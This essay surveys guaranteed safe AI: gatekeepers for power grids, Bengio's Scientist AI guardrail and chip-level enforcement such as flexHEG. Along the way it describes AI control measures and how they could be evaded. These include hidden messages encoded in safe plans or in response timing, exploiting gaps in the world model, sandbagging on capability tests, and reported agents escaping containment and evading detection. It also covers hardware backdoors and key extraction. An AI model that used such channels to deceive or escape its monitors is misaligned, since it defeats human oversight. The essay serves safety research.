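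Suppose the grid has a large battery and gas generators that take ten minutes to start. According to the world model, supply may fall short of demand by up to 120 megawatts. The backup controller starts the generators and lets the battery fill the gap until they are running. In the worst case the battery supplies 120 megawatts for ten minutes, or 20 megawatt-hours. The backup can therefore recover the grid whenever the battery holds at least 20 megawatt-hours.

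The battery now holds 32 megawatt-hours. To save money, the AI proposes leaving the generators off and relying on the battery for the next five minutes. This would use at most 10 megawatt-hours, leaving at least 22. The backup needs at most 20, so the verifier allows it. Suppose the battery does fall to 22 and the AI proposes the same thing again. That could leave only 12, so the verifier refuses, and the backup takes over with 22 megawatt-hours in the battery.

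The design works for any number of steps, by induction. The backup can recover the grid at the start, and every action the verifier allows keeps this true. If the verifier refuses an action or runs out of time, the backup takes over from a state the previous check covered. A slow verifier therefore costs money but doesn't make the grid less safe. Ammann recommends checking at least two steps ahead, to leave time to switch to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable region.

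This is a good answer to Dickson's objection that guarantees may be possible only over short periods. A short guarantee is enough if a safe handover is available when it ends, but small risks still add up over many such periods.

The backup relies on the same world model as the AI controller. Suppose a power station fails and the shortfall is 240 megawatts, twice the assumed maximum. A battery holding 22 megawatt-hours would last five and a half minutes, but the generators need ten. The monitor would detect the shortfall at once, but the backup couldn't prevent a blackout. If demand instead rose slowly until the shortfall was 130 megawatts, covering those ten minutes would take just under 22 megawatt-hours, and the backup would succeed. So the backup protects against modelling errors only when they are small enough, or develop slowly enough, for its spare capacity to cover them.

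Some tasks have no suitable backup. A simple controller can return a power grid to a stable state, but no controller can take back weapon instructions that an AI agent has already emailed to someone.

### Hidden messages and unique solutions

Even a safe plan can carry a hidden message. Suppose the isolated AI schedules 40 generators for each half-hour of a day, and each generator can run at any of ten levels. If every combination were safe, the AI could encode about 6,400 bits in its choice, or roughly 800 characters of text. An accomplice or a copy of the AI running elsewhere could decode the message if they saw the schedule. Hiding messages in ordinary-looking content is called steganography.

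To prevent this, Ammann proposes that the AI prove its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its response conveys at most one bit. For example, the operator could ask for the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI would have to prove that no cheaper safe schedule exists, which is usually much harder than proving that one schedule is safe.

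If only one plan can pass, the AI also can't search among passing plans for one that exploits an error in the world model. But asking for the cheapest plan can bring the problem back, since a plan may be cheapest only because the model is wrong about it. It would be less risky to give the AI a fixed list of schedules and ask for the first one that is safe and costs under £1 million. The AI would then have to rule out every earlier schedule.

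The one-bit limit applies to each answer, so an AI that answers every half-hour could convey up to 17,520 bits a year. A commenter on Ammann's essay pointed out that an AI could also signal through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The certificate can also contain a message, so only the checker should read it. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice of solution can carry. With 16 acceptable schedules, for example, the choice can carry four bits.

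### How much catastrophic risk does this cover?

Ammann limits the scope of guaranteed safe AI to systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, and for which current tests and safety training are probably inadequate. Such systems might manipulate the people they talk to, copy themselves to other computers or carry out research to improve themselves. Ammann excludes AI that could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. This exclusion is sensible because an AI that knew of a physical effect missing from the world model could use it to cause harm with an action that passes every check. It is hard to see how anyone would test for this ability in advance.

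Like the research field known as AI control, the approach treats the AI as untrustworthy and tries to get useful work from it anyway, without trying to change its goals. Ammann prefers fields with settled science, which excludes chatbots. Under Dalrymple's similar 2024 criteria, experts should agree on how the system works and be able to measure it, and there should be an existing method to compare with the AI. The electricity grid fits these criteria well. Some of Dalrymple's other candidates, such as epidemics and research planning, fit less well because they depend heavily on people's decisions.

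Keeping every developer's most capable AI behind a gatekeeper could prevent many catastrophes, because the AI couldn't freely persuade anyone and could affect the world only through checked outputs. But developers would have to give up open-ended conversation and most of what general-purpose agents do. One of Ammann's commenters asked what share of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were limited to tasks with provably sound and unique solutions, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

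If only some developers use gatekeepers, the gatekeepers can prevent accidents in the systems they control, but they can't stop someone from using another company's AI to design a pathogen. Ammann replies that many narrow applications, such as verified software for power grids and water supplies, could together protect a large part of society.

This helps most against attacks on software. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from "pure cyber", meaning attacks that don't rely on methods such as phishing or tampering with suppliers. The estimate covers money lost in ordinary attacks, so it is a poor guide to catastrophes.

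Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper, gives power infrastructure as an example in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with him and Ammann on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. A guarantee there might put the chance of leaving the specified limits at one in a million. The host, Nathan Labenz, finds the approach clear for self-driving cars and household robots but "fuzzier" for general systems like language models. Ammann and Goldhaber present the approach as one part of a broader portfolio. That seems right, since by itself it mainly covers accidents in critical infrastructure and some attacks on that infrastructure. It would cover much more only if nearly all developers adopted it.

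### The plan for international agreement

The 2024 thesis included a plan for getting developers and governments to adopt gatekeepers. Dalrymple hoped to convince scientists around the world that AI with quantitative guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years. In the meantime, such AI would have to provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple argued that cooperating could be in everyone's interest under those conditions.

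The argument uses a simple game with two players, who could be countries or companies. Each chooses between "safe", which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, and "mainstream", which means using it without that restriction. A score of 1 stands for winning the race with unconstrained AI that turns out well, and 0 for a catastrophe. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe if a mainstream player wins, and 0.6% if a safe one does. The safe route takes ten years, during which it earns about 17% of what unconstrained AI would. Each player's expected score is then:

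| Player's own choice | If the other chooses safe | If the other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so neither gains by switching if both choose safe or both choose mainstream. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With these numbers, a player should choose safe only if the other is at least 57% likely to do so.

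The result depends heavily on how dangerous the players think unconstrained AI is. Dalrymple chose the 50% figure as the least confident assumption, not as a forecast. If the players put the risk below about 35% and everything else stays the same, mainstream becomes the better choice even against a safe opponent. Having more players also makes cooperation harder. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is about 35%.

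In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Ammann doesn't argue for this judgement at length, but Dalrymple's game suggests two possible reasons. Faster AI progress means that players give up more by holding back for ten years, and openly available models add players who aren't part of any agreement.

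### How the programme changed course

In November 2023, ARIA published the outline behind the programme, Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The 2024 thesis divided the work into three areas, each meant to challenge a common objection. Teams working on tools would challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, a machine-learning team the claim that AI which meets such specifications can't compete with other AI, and application teams the claim that nobody would use it. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration, in at least one narrow domain, of certified AI that beat existing methods on both performance and robustness.

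By April 2025, nine research teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning work. It offered £18 million to a single organisation, which had to be a British non-profit with excellent cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could take part only by creating or partnering with a separate non-profit. The conditions were strict because the research could be dangerous. Dalrymple had warned in the 2024 thesis that success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse.

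ARIA had planned to choose a winner in November 2025, but it cancelled the competition and redirected the £18 million to tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would probably have found no suitable winner. After hearing this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

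ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems such as electricity grids, but let existing projects finish. The round was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. ARIA says on the programme's website that AI progress has proved this assumption false.

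Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), its directors typically serve for three years, and Dalrymple had served for almost that long. The change is therefore weak evidence of disagreement about the programme.

ARIA's May 2026 thesis put cybersecurity first, and a call for proposals offered £20 million the same month. ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software. An attack through a network can succeed only if the software does something its designers didn't intend, so a proof that rules out all such behaviour would also rule out these attacks. The argument is strong for flaws in code, but as ARIA acknowledges, the specification may be incomplete or the threat model may omit a real method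 of attack.

ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team of attackers to test every project. The work runs in eight-week cycles, and the builders have the first six weeks to write and verify a component. The attackers, who can watch the whole process, then have a week to break it. The builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. This is a useful check on the proofs because a successful attack would point to a faulty assumption that the proof checker can't detect.

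ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed a further deadline of 31 October 2026 for teams seeking £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. In August, ARIA moved the programme into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. It is too early to judge the results, because the first cycles were due to begin in September and the programme ends in late 2027.

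### A sensible response or a retreat?

The case for the new course is that frontier developers have budgets much larger than £18 million, and their models have become very good at finding proofs without ARIA's help. ARIA could probably add more by building tools for those models to use. Dalrymple also expects developers to train new models with the tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests.

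Cybersecurity has also become more urgent. In its call, ARIA notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether formal methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs, in which programmers worldwide fixed date errors before 2000. Verified software would also protect against AI that no gatekeeper controls, which matters more if international agreement is unlikely.

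The electricity grid shows how much the aim has changed. ARIA originally hoped to certify an AI that balances a grid. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, which could protect messages between a control room and its substations. These messages once travelled over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. A firewall is more achievable and could prevent serious attacks, but it wouldn't show that an AI can run the grid safely.

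This is why the change also looks like a retreat. The machine-learning team would have tested whether certified AI can compete with ordinary AI, one of the claims sceptics doubt most. Frontier models may learn to write proofs without public funding, but it is less clear that their developers will train small, certifiable controllers for power grids. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can resist skilled attackers. If the new projects succeed, they will show that AI makes such software cheaper and extends it to larger systems, but they will provide little evidence about AI that controls physical systems.

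Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter replied that safety depends on security, because a hostile state could otherwise steal and use a powerful model. This is a good reason to count the work as part of AI safety, and software for containing AI agents is fairly close to the original idea. But the work is not the demonstration of the full approach that Hatfield-Dodds had earlier requested.

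The new course is probably a better use of the remaining money, but it leaves the original claim untested. Ammann hasn't abandoned that claim. The May 2026 thesis still lists certified systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a possible later application. A convincing test would compare a certified controller with a grid operator's existing methods in a realistic simulation, and let independent engineers introduce faults that the world model leaves out.

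## Estimating the probability of harm with a non-agentic AI

A gatekeeper for an electricity grid can rely on a world model that engineers wrote and checked. Nobody has such a model for most of what AI agents do, such as writing software or negotiating with suppliers. Yoshua Bengio proposes training a second AI that learns how the world works from data and estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm. If the estimate is above a set limit, a guardrail blocks the action. Bengio calls the second system Scientist AI because it should explain and predict as a scientist does, but without goals of its own.

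Bengio wants a guardrail without goals because one with goals might behave as some recent AI agents have, or let another AI do so. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* reports that in 2026 agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

Bengio and twelve co-authors set out the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggested using the system to speed up science and to monitor agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. The design is meant to increase intelligence while limiting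 goals and the means to act.

### Why the average can mislead

Scientist AI would consider multiple theories of the world, each starting with a weight called its prior. We multiply each prior by the probability, under that theory, of the data we then observe, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. The new weights are called the posterior.

Suppose an AI agent that runs a town's water supply proposes halving the chlorine dose for a week, and "harm" means that the water makes someone ill. Here are three theories with made-up numbers:

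| Theory | Prior | Probability of last month's test results | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipes are clean | 40% | 0.7 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Bacteria survive in a few pipes | 40% | 0.2 | 20% | 1% |
| Bacteria grow in an old reservoir | 20% | 0.2 | 10% | 30% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is about 3.3%. If the limit is 5%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the agent go ahead. But if the reservoir theory is true, the real risk is 30%.

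*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one member has the correct theory but nobody knows which. A vote fails when that member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, the true risk can't exceed that estimate. The committee can still ignore theories that the data have nearly ruled out. In the water example, a cautious guardrail blocks the action because the reservoir theory is still plausible.

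An operator who trusts the weights might reasonably accept the 3.3%. The cautious rule is for people who want a limit on the true risk, whichever theory is right.

### The bound and its assumptions

To make this precise, we need to define "plausible". Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight. A theory stays in the plausible set if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Their main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

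P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) in the plausible set

for every action at every time, provided that α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory.

The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data, which means the data seldom reduce its weight much. The chance that its weight *ever* falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, the chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is at most 5%. So if α is small enough, the true theory probably stays in the set, in which case the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

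In the water example, the smallest prior is 20%. For a 95% guarantee whichever theory is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. If α is 0.9%, all three theories are plausible, and the guardrail blocks the action. If four more tests then come back clean, and each result is twice as likely under the first two theories as under the third, the reservoir theory's weight falls from 10% to about 0.7%, and it drops out of the plausible set. The highest remaining estimate is 1%, so the guardrail allows the lower dose.

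The bound requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the list is countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and that someone can calculate the weights and the probability of harm under each theory. It holds even if conditions change or the agent's own actions affect the data. A simpler version picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. This version assumes independent observations from a fixed process, and it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

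The prior causes a serious practical problem. Suppose the theories are computer programs and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior. If the true theory needs 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The plausible set could then include some very strange theories. More data would eliminate many of them, but it wouldn't change the relative weights of two theories that agree about everything observed and disagree only about an action nobody has tried. The guardrail could block a harmless new action indefinitely because of one such theory.

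### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines each action's average reward, and all 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at the start. Each reward also includes random noise. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but it "explodes" and ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold. The actions with the highest average reward are therefore also the most dangerous, as the most profitable actions might be for a company that puts profit before safety.

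The experiment compared the guardrails over 10,000 games. One guardrail used the true string, which would not be available in practice. It almost eliminated explosions when the limit on the probability of harm was strict, but not when the limit was 10% per action. This is unsurprising, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk cause an explosion about 93% of the time. A guardrail that used the average over theories also prevented explosions under strict limits and often failed under looser ones.

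The cautious guardrail's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often exploded. For values in between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

This result is discouraging for the bound because each string has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and values near zero made the guardrail nearly useless to the agent. At larger values, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When the true probability of harm was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could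 show the agent which actions are harmless.

### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

The 2024 bound assumes that someone can calculate the posterior. This is impossible in practice for theories about the whole world, so a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and training might give that network hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that two features of training make hidden goals unlikely.

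The first is how they label the data. A language model learns to continue text, including text by people who lie or fear death. The predictor would instead treat measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that someone made a claim. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the predictor learns that the society wrote this, and has to estimate separately whether it is true. The paper states what such a labelling system must do but does not yet give an algorithm.

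The second feature is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its predictions. Suppose a predictor gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, and the bank fails because savers trust the forecast and withdraw their money. If the predictor had given a 2% chance, the bank would have survived. Either forecast would have looked accurate, so scoring forecasts after the event could teach the predictor to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Scientist AI would instead train on a fixed dataset, and data about later events could be added only for a future training run.

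The trained predictor can also act as a guardrail on its own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. The system compares that risk with the risk of withholding the answer, and withholds it. This guardrail relies on one overall estimate, so in the water example it would start from the 3.3% average rather than that example's 30%. A strict limit is supposed to compensate for using the average.

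The central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would add too much risk even with the guardrail in place. We group all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the true posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance of producing a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

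The proof takes only a few lines, so the main question is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

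They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and independence seems very unlikely here. A predictor that underestimates how easily a chatbot can influence people might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors and show that R is too large, but a failed search wouldn't prove that it is small.

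### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published this safety case, non-technical accounts of the design, and research on existing models. In one study listed by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could easily locate the disturbance. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is evidence of a problem that Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI avoids it.

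LawZero's resources have grown much faster than its published results. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts it at $40 million. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. In September, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada.

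In December 2026, LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development. It says on its website that the system "operates without hidden goals or preferences, eliminating the risks caused by misalignment". The safety case supports a much weaker claim, which depends on R and C being small and covers only dangers that arise from the predictor itself.

### How the guarantee differs from a formal proof

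A valid formal proof covers every case in its world model, and more computation doesn't strengthen it. Scientist AI's guarantee improves gradually, because more computation should bring the network's answers closer to the posterior, and more data should bring the posterior closer to the truth. The network may still be confident and wrong about some rare question, which might be the one that matters. No small program can check the network's answer the way it could check a proof certificate.

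Both kinds of guarantee can fail because of something missing from the world model. Bayesian learning can correct a poor choice among the theories it considers, but it can't give weight to a theory with a prior of zero. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues prove that in cases like this the posterior will put almost all its weight on one theory, then on the other, infinitely many times. A guardrail that used these weights could therefore rely almost entirely on a false theory.

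Bengio proposes considering every theory that people can express in language, mathematics or code, which makes it less likely that the true one is missing. This is an advantage over a handwritten model, but it makes the posterior much harder to approximate. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The 2024 paper leaves open how to correct for such errors.

The approach falls under the loosest part of the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI, which accepts estimates that become accurate as computation increases. It is most useful where nobody can write a world model that experts would accept.

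### Does a predictor become an agent in a loop?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a predictor becomes an agent once someone puts it in a loop. Suppose a fraudster asks a predictor how likely each of a thousand possible emails is to persuade a bank clerk to transfer money. A short program sends the email rated most likely to work, adds the clerk's reply to the next question and repeats. The whole system now has a goal, even though the predictor still has none. AI that only answers questions, often called tool AI, may therefore not stay that way, because people who want things done have a strong incentive to add the loop.

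Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents this way, but reply that the goal would then be written in ordinary code that others can inspect, and that the guardrail could check each action. This improves on a goal hidden in a neural network. However, the fraudster can remove the guardrail, and the safety case excludes deliberate misuse and leaves the safety of such agents to future work. The objection therefore shows that the safety of a non-agentic AI depends on who uses it. A developer who controls access to the predictor could still use it to supervise agents.

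A predictor can also influence people without a loop. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumed the worst case, a question-answering AI that wants to escape and has at least one possible answer that would get it released. One of the paper's solutions was to let the AI choose only from a list of answers believed to be safe. LawZero hopes to prevent its AI from ever wanting to escape. A predictor that gives only a single probability has little room to manipulate anyone, but Scientist AI is also meant to explain its answers in ordinary language, which gives it more room.

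### Can it compete with agents?

TRT World reports that Bengio told the Guardian the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. One reason is that companies already have agents and will want to keep using them. But they would have to pay for a second system of similar ability and run it before each important action.

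According to the safety case, the predictor could learn as much as a language model from the same data and computing power, but no experiment has tested this. The design also calls for training the predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model, and even C$300 million is far less than the leading developers spend.

False alarms are another problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard (2026)* proves that, for some policies, a guard that blocks every forbidden output of a language model must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A guardrail based on probabilities allows some errors, but its operator still has to choose between missing more dangers and blocking more useful work. Competition will push companies to accept more missed dangers.

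### Someone still has to define harm

A guardrail can estimate the probability of harm only if someone has specified what counts as harm. Designers could do this in ordinary language, and the predictor could give weight to several interpretations of what they wrote. For example, an instruction not to "endanger patients" might or might not cover a painful but useful treatment, and a cautious guardrail could take both readings into account. This avoids some of the difficulty of writing a formal specification, but the designers still have to mention the right dangers.

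The system must also distinguish harm from a record of harm. Suppose an agent could disable the sensor that detects contaminated water. Under one theory, harm occurs when people drink contaminated water. Under another, it occurs when the sensor reports contamination. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well. The 2024 bound helps because a small enough α keeps both in the plausible set. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

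Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that withstands optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that their own definition needn't be perfect, because training never rewards the predictor for avoiding or causing the harm it defines. This protects the predictor from Goodhart's law, but an agent searching for plans that pass the harm check could still exploit flaws in the definition.

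## Hardware that checks compliance before it runs a program

Gatekeepers, guardrails and proof checkers are programs, and whoever controls a computer can usually remove the programs on it. A developer in a hurry could switch off a gatekeeper, and a thief who copies an AI model could run it without one. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI therefore want to build the check into the chip, so that a program without a valid proof or permission won't run. Such hardware could also help honest operators show others that a proof applies to the machine they are using.

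### Is this the machine the proof describes?

Dickson doubts that anyone could show this. A buyer could check every line of a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful, but the machine might still have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. To rule these out, the buyer would need the full design and have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components. Giving people that much access would create new security risks. Chatbots are harder still to verify, because their users never see the computer. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

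Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. The usual method is attestation. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip loads a program, it calculates a short fingerprint of the code, which changes if anyone alters even one character. A user then sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns the number and the fingerprint, digitally signed with the secret key. The user checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an earlier answer.

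This answers more of the objection than Dickson acknowledged, because a chatbot user could confirm which program a computer on another continent has loaded. But the signature doesn't show that the chip runs the program correctly, and anyone who steals the secret key can impersonate the chip. Ammann accepts that people also need reasons to trust the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe devices that help protect their keys by erasing them when sensors for temperature, pressure, and electric and magnetic fields detect an intrusion. An attacker who opens such a device can't use it to sign anything, but could disable it by deliberately setting off the sensors.

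Sensors that detect intrusion don't help if someone sabotages the chip before it leaves the factory, because nobody has to open the finished chip. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. They list tamper detection with formal guarantees and chips that are easier to inspect among the open problems.

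### Contracts that a machine enforces

Tegmark and Omohundro's full scheme adds rules about when a machine may act and who may change those rules. Suppose a city wants delivery drones to stay below 120 metres. Each drone's flight program is proof-carrying code, meaning it comes with a proof that it never steers the drone above that height. The drone's control chip is provably compliant hardware, which checks the proof before powering the motors.

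The conditions that the chip checks form a provable contract. Besides the proof, the contract might require a signature from a licensed operator. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to a smart contract, which is blockchain code that carries out a transaction once certain conditions hold. A provable contract controls a physical device in the same way.

Someone who can't break a contract might try to rewrite it, so a provable meta-contract controls changes to other contracts. For example, it might allow a new limit of 150 metres only if the aviation authority and two thirds of the city's districts sign the change. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people in charge of a dangerous facility. A meta-contract could prevent a small group from changing the rules alone.

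Tegmark and Omohundro claim that this makes it "provably physically impossible" to violate a contract. The claim is too strong, because a drone that receives a false altitude reading can fly too high while passing every check. They recognise part of this difficulty, since their list of open problems includes sensors with provably valid readings. They also suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values, but this would bring back the hardest problems of writing specifications.

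### A supervisor inside the chip's enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more concrete design for AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report that ARIA commissioned. Dalrymple, who had the original idea, and Ammann are co-authors.

A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip goes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt data and sign statements about what the AI chip has done. It can also enforce rules if its owner or a regulator wants. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

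Keeping the memory inside the enclosure is important. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers by attaching less than $1,000 worth of equipment to the memory.

The guarantee is "flexible" because the rules are in software that people can update. The owner might control the rules, or a change might need signatures from several governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest the devices could require an update every three months and stop working without one.

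The proposed devices could confirm roughly where a chip is, limit the computing power used to train a model, or require tests during training. They could also encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. A country could then let a rival use its best model without letting the rival copy it or remove the safeguards.

### One training run

Suppose a developer wants to use 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model on 5,000 of these chips. The developer sends a regulator the fingerprint of the training program, the identities of the chips and the number of operations. Once the developer meets the conditions of its licence, the regulator signs a permission that lists these details and expires after 90 days.

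Each guarantee processor checks the signature, the expiry date and the program's fingerprint. If the developer has removed a safety test from the program since applying, the fingerprint no longer matches and the chip won't start. The chips also confirm one another's identities and encrypt the data they exchange, so an unlisted chip can't join.

Each chip's share is 2 × 10²¹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a chip uses up its share in about 58 days. The guarantee processor counts the operations and stops the chip when it reaches the limit.

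The developer might try to avoid the limit by saving the partly trained model and continuing under a second permission. To prevent this, the guarantee processors could encrypt every saved copy so that only another flexHEG device can open it, and attach a signed total of the operations used so far. The next device would then continue counting from that total instead of starting at zero.

The chips check a signature, which shows only that the regulator approved the run, not that the model is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to check a proof instead. A permission is more practical while "safe" has no formal definition for language models. But engineers might be able to prove that the guarantee processor's own software never starts a run without a valid permission, similar to what researchers have already proved about the seL4 kernel.

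### How close is this to working?

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. They also warn that updating the checks as AI changes may be slow and expensive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler measures at the same time. One is offline licensing, in which a chip does a limited amount of work before its owner has to load a new permission. Another is to restrict each chip's high-speed data exchange to a fixed set of other chips, which makes it harder to assemble a large cluster secretly.

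Engineers could also adapt existing equipment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses retrofits, firmware changes and a new role for the network controller, which handles the data that enters and leaves a server. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. These may be enough to deter a company's employees, but probably not a government that owns the building.

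Rival governments would also need evidence that factories had built the approved design. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking a sample of components apart. If 1% of chips contain a backdoor, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This is encouraging because a large secret training run would need thousands of altered chips. But inspectors must also recognise the backdoor, and a single extra capacitor among billions of components is easy to miss.

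Even perfect hardware couldn't enforce every useful rule. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem. The hardware also can't determine why someone is running a program. An AI that searches software for flaws does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

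### What chip makers and legislators have done

By late 2026, chip makers and legislators had made more progress on locating chips than on controlling which programs the chips run, mainly because advanced AI chips were being smuggled to China despite US export restrictions.

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their AI chips. Nvidia says it uses cryptographic attestation to check the integrity of each chip. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia gave no start date. TechSpot notes that the software can't disable a chip, so it falls far short of a flexHEG.

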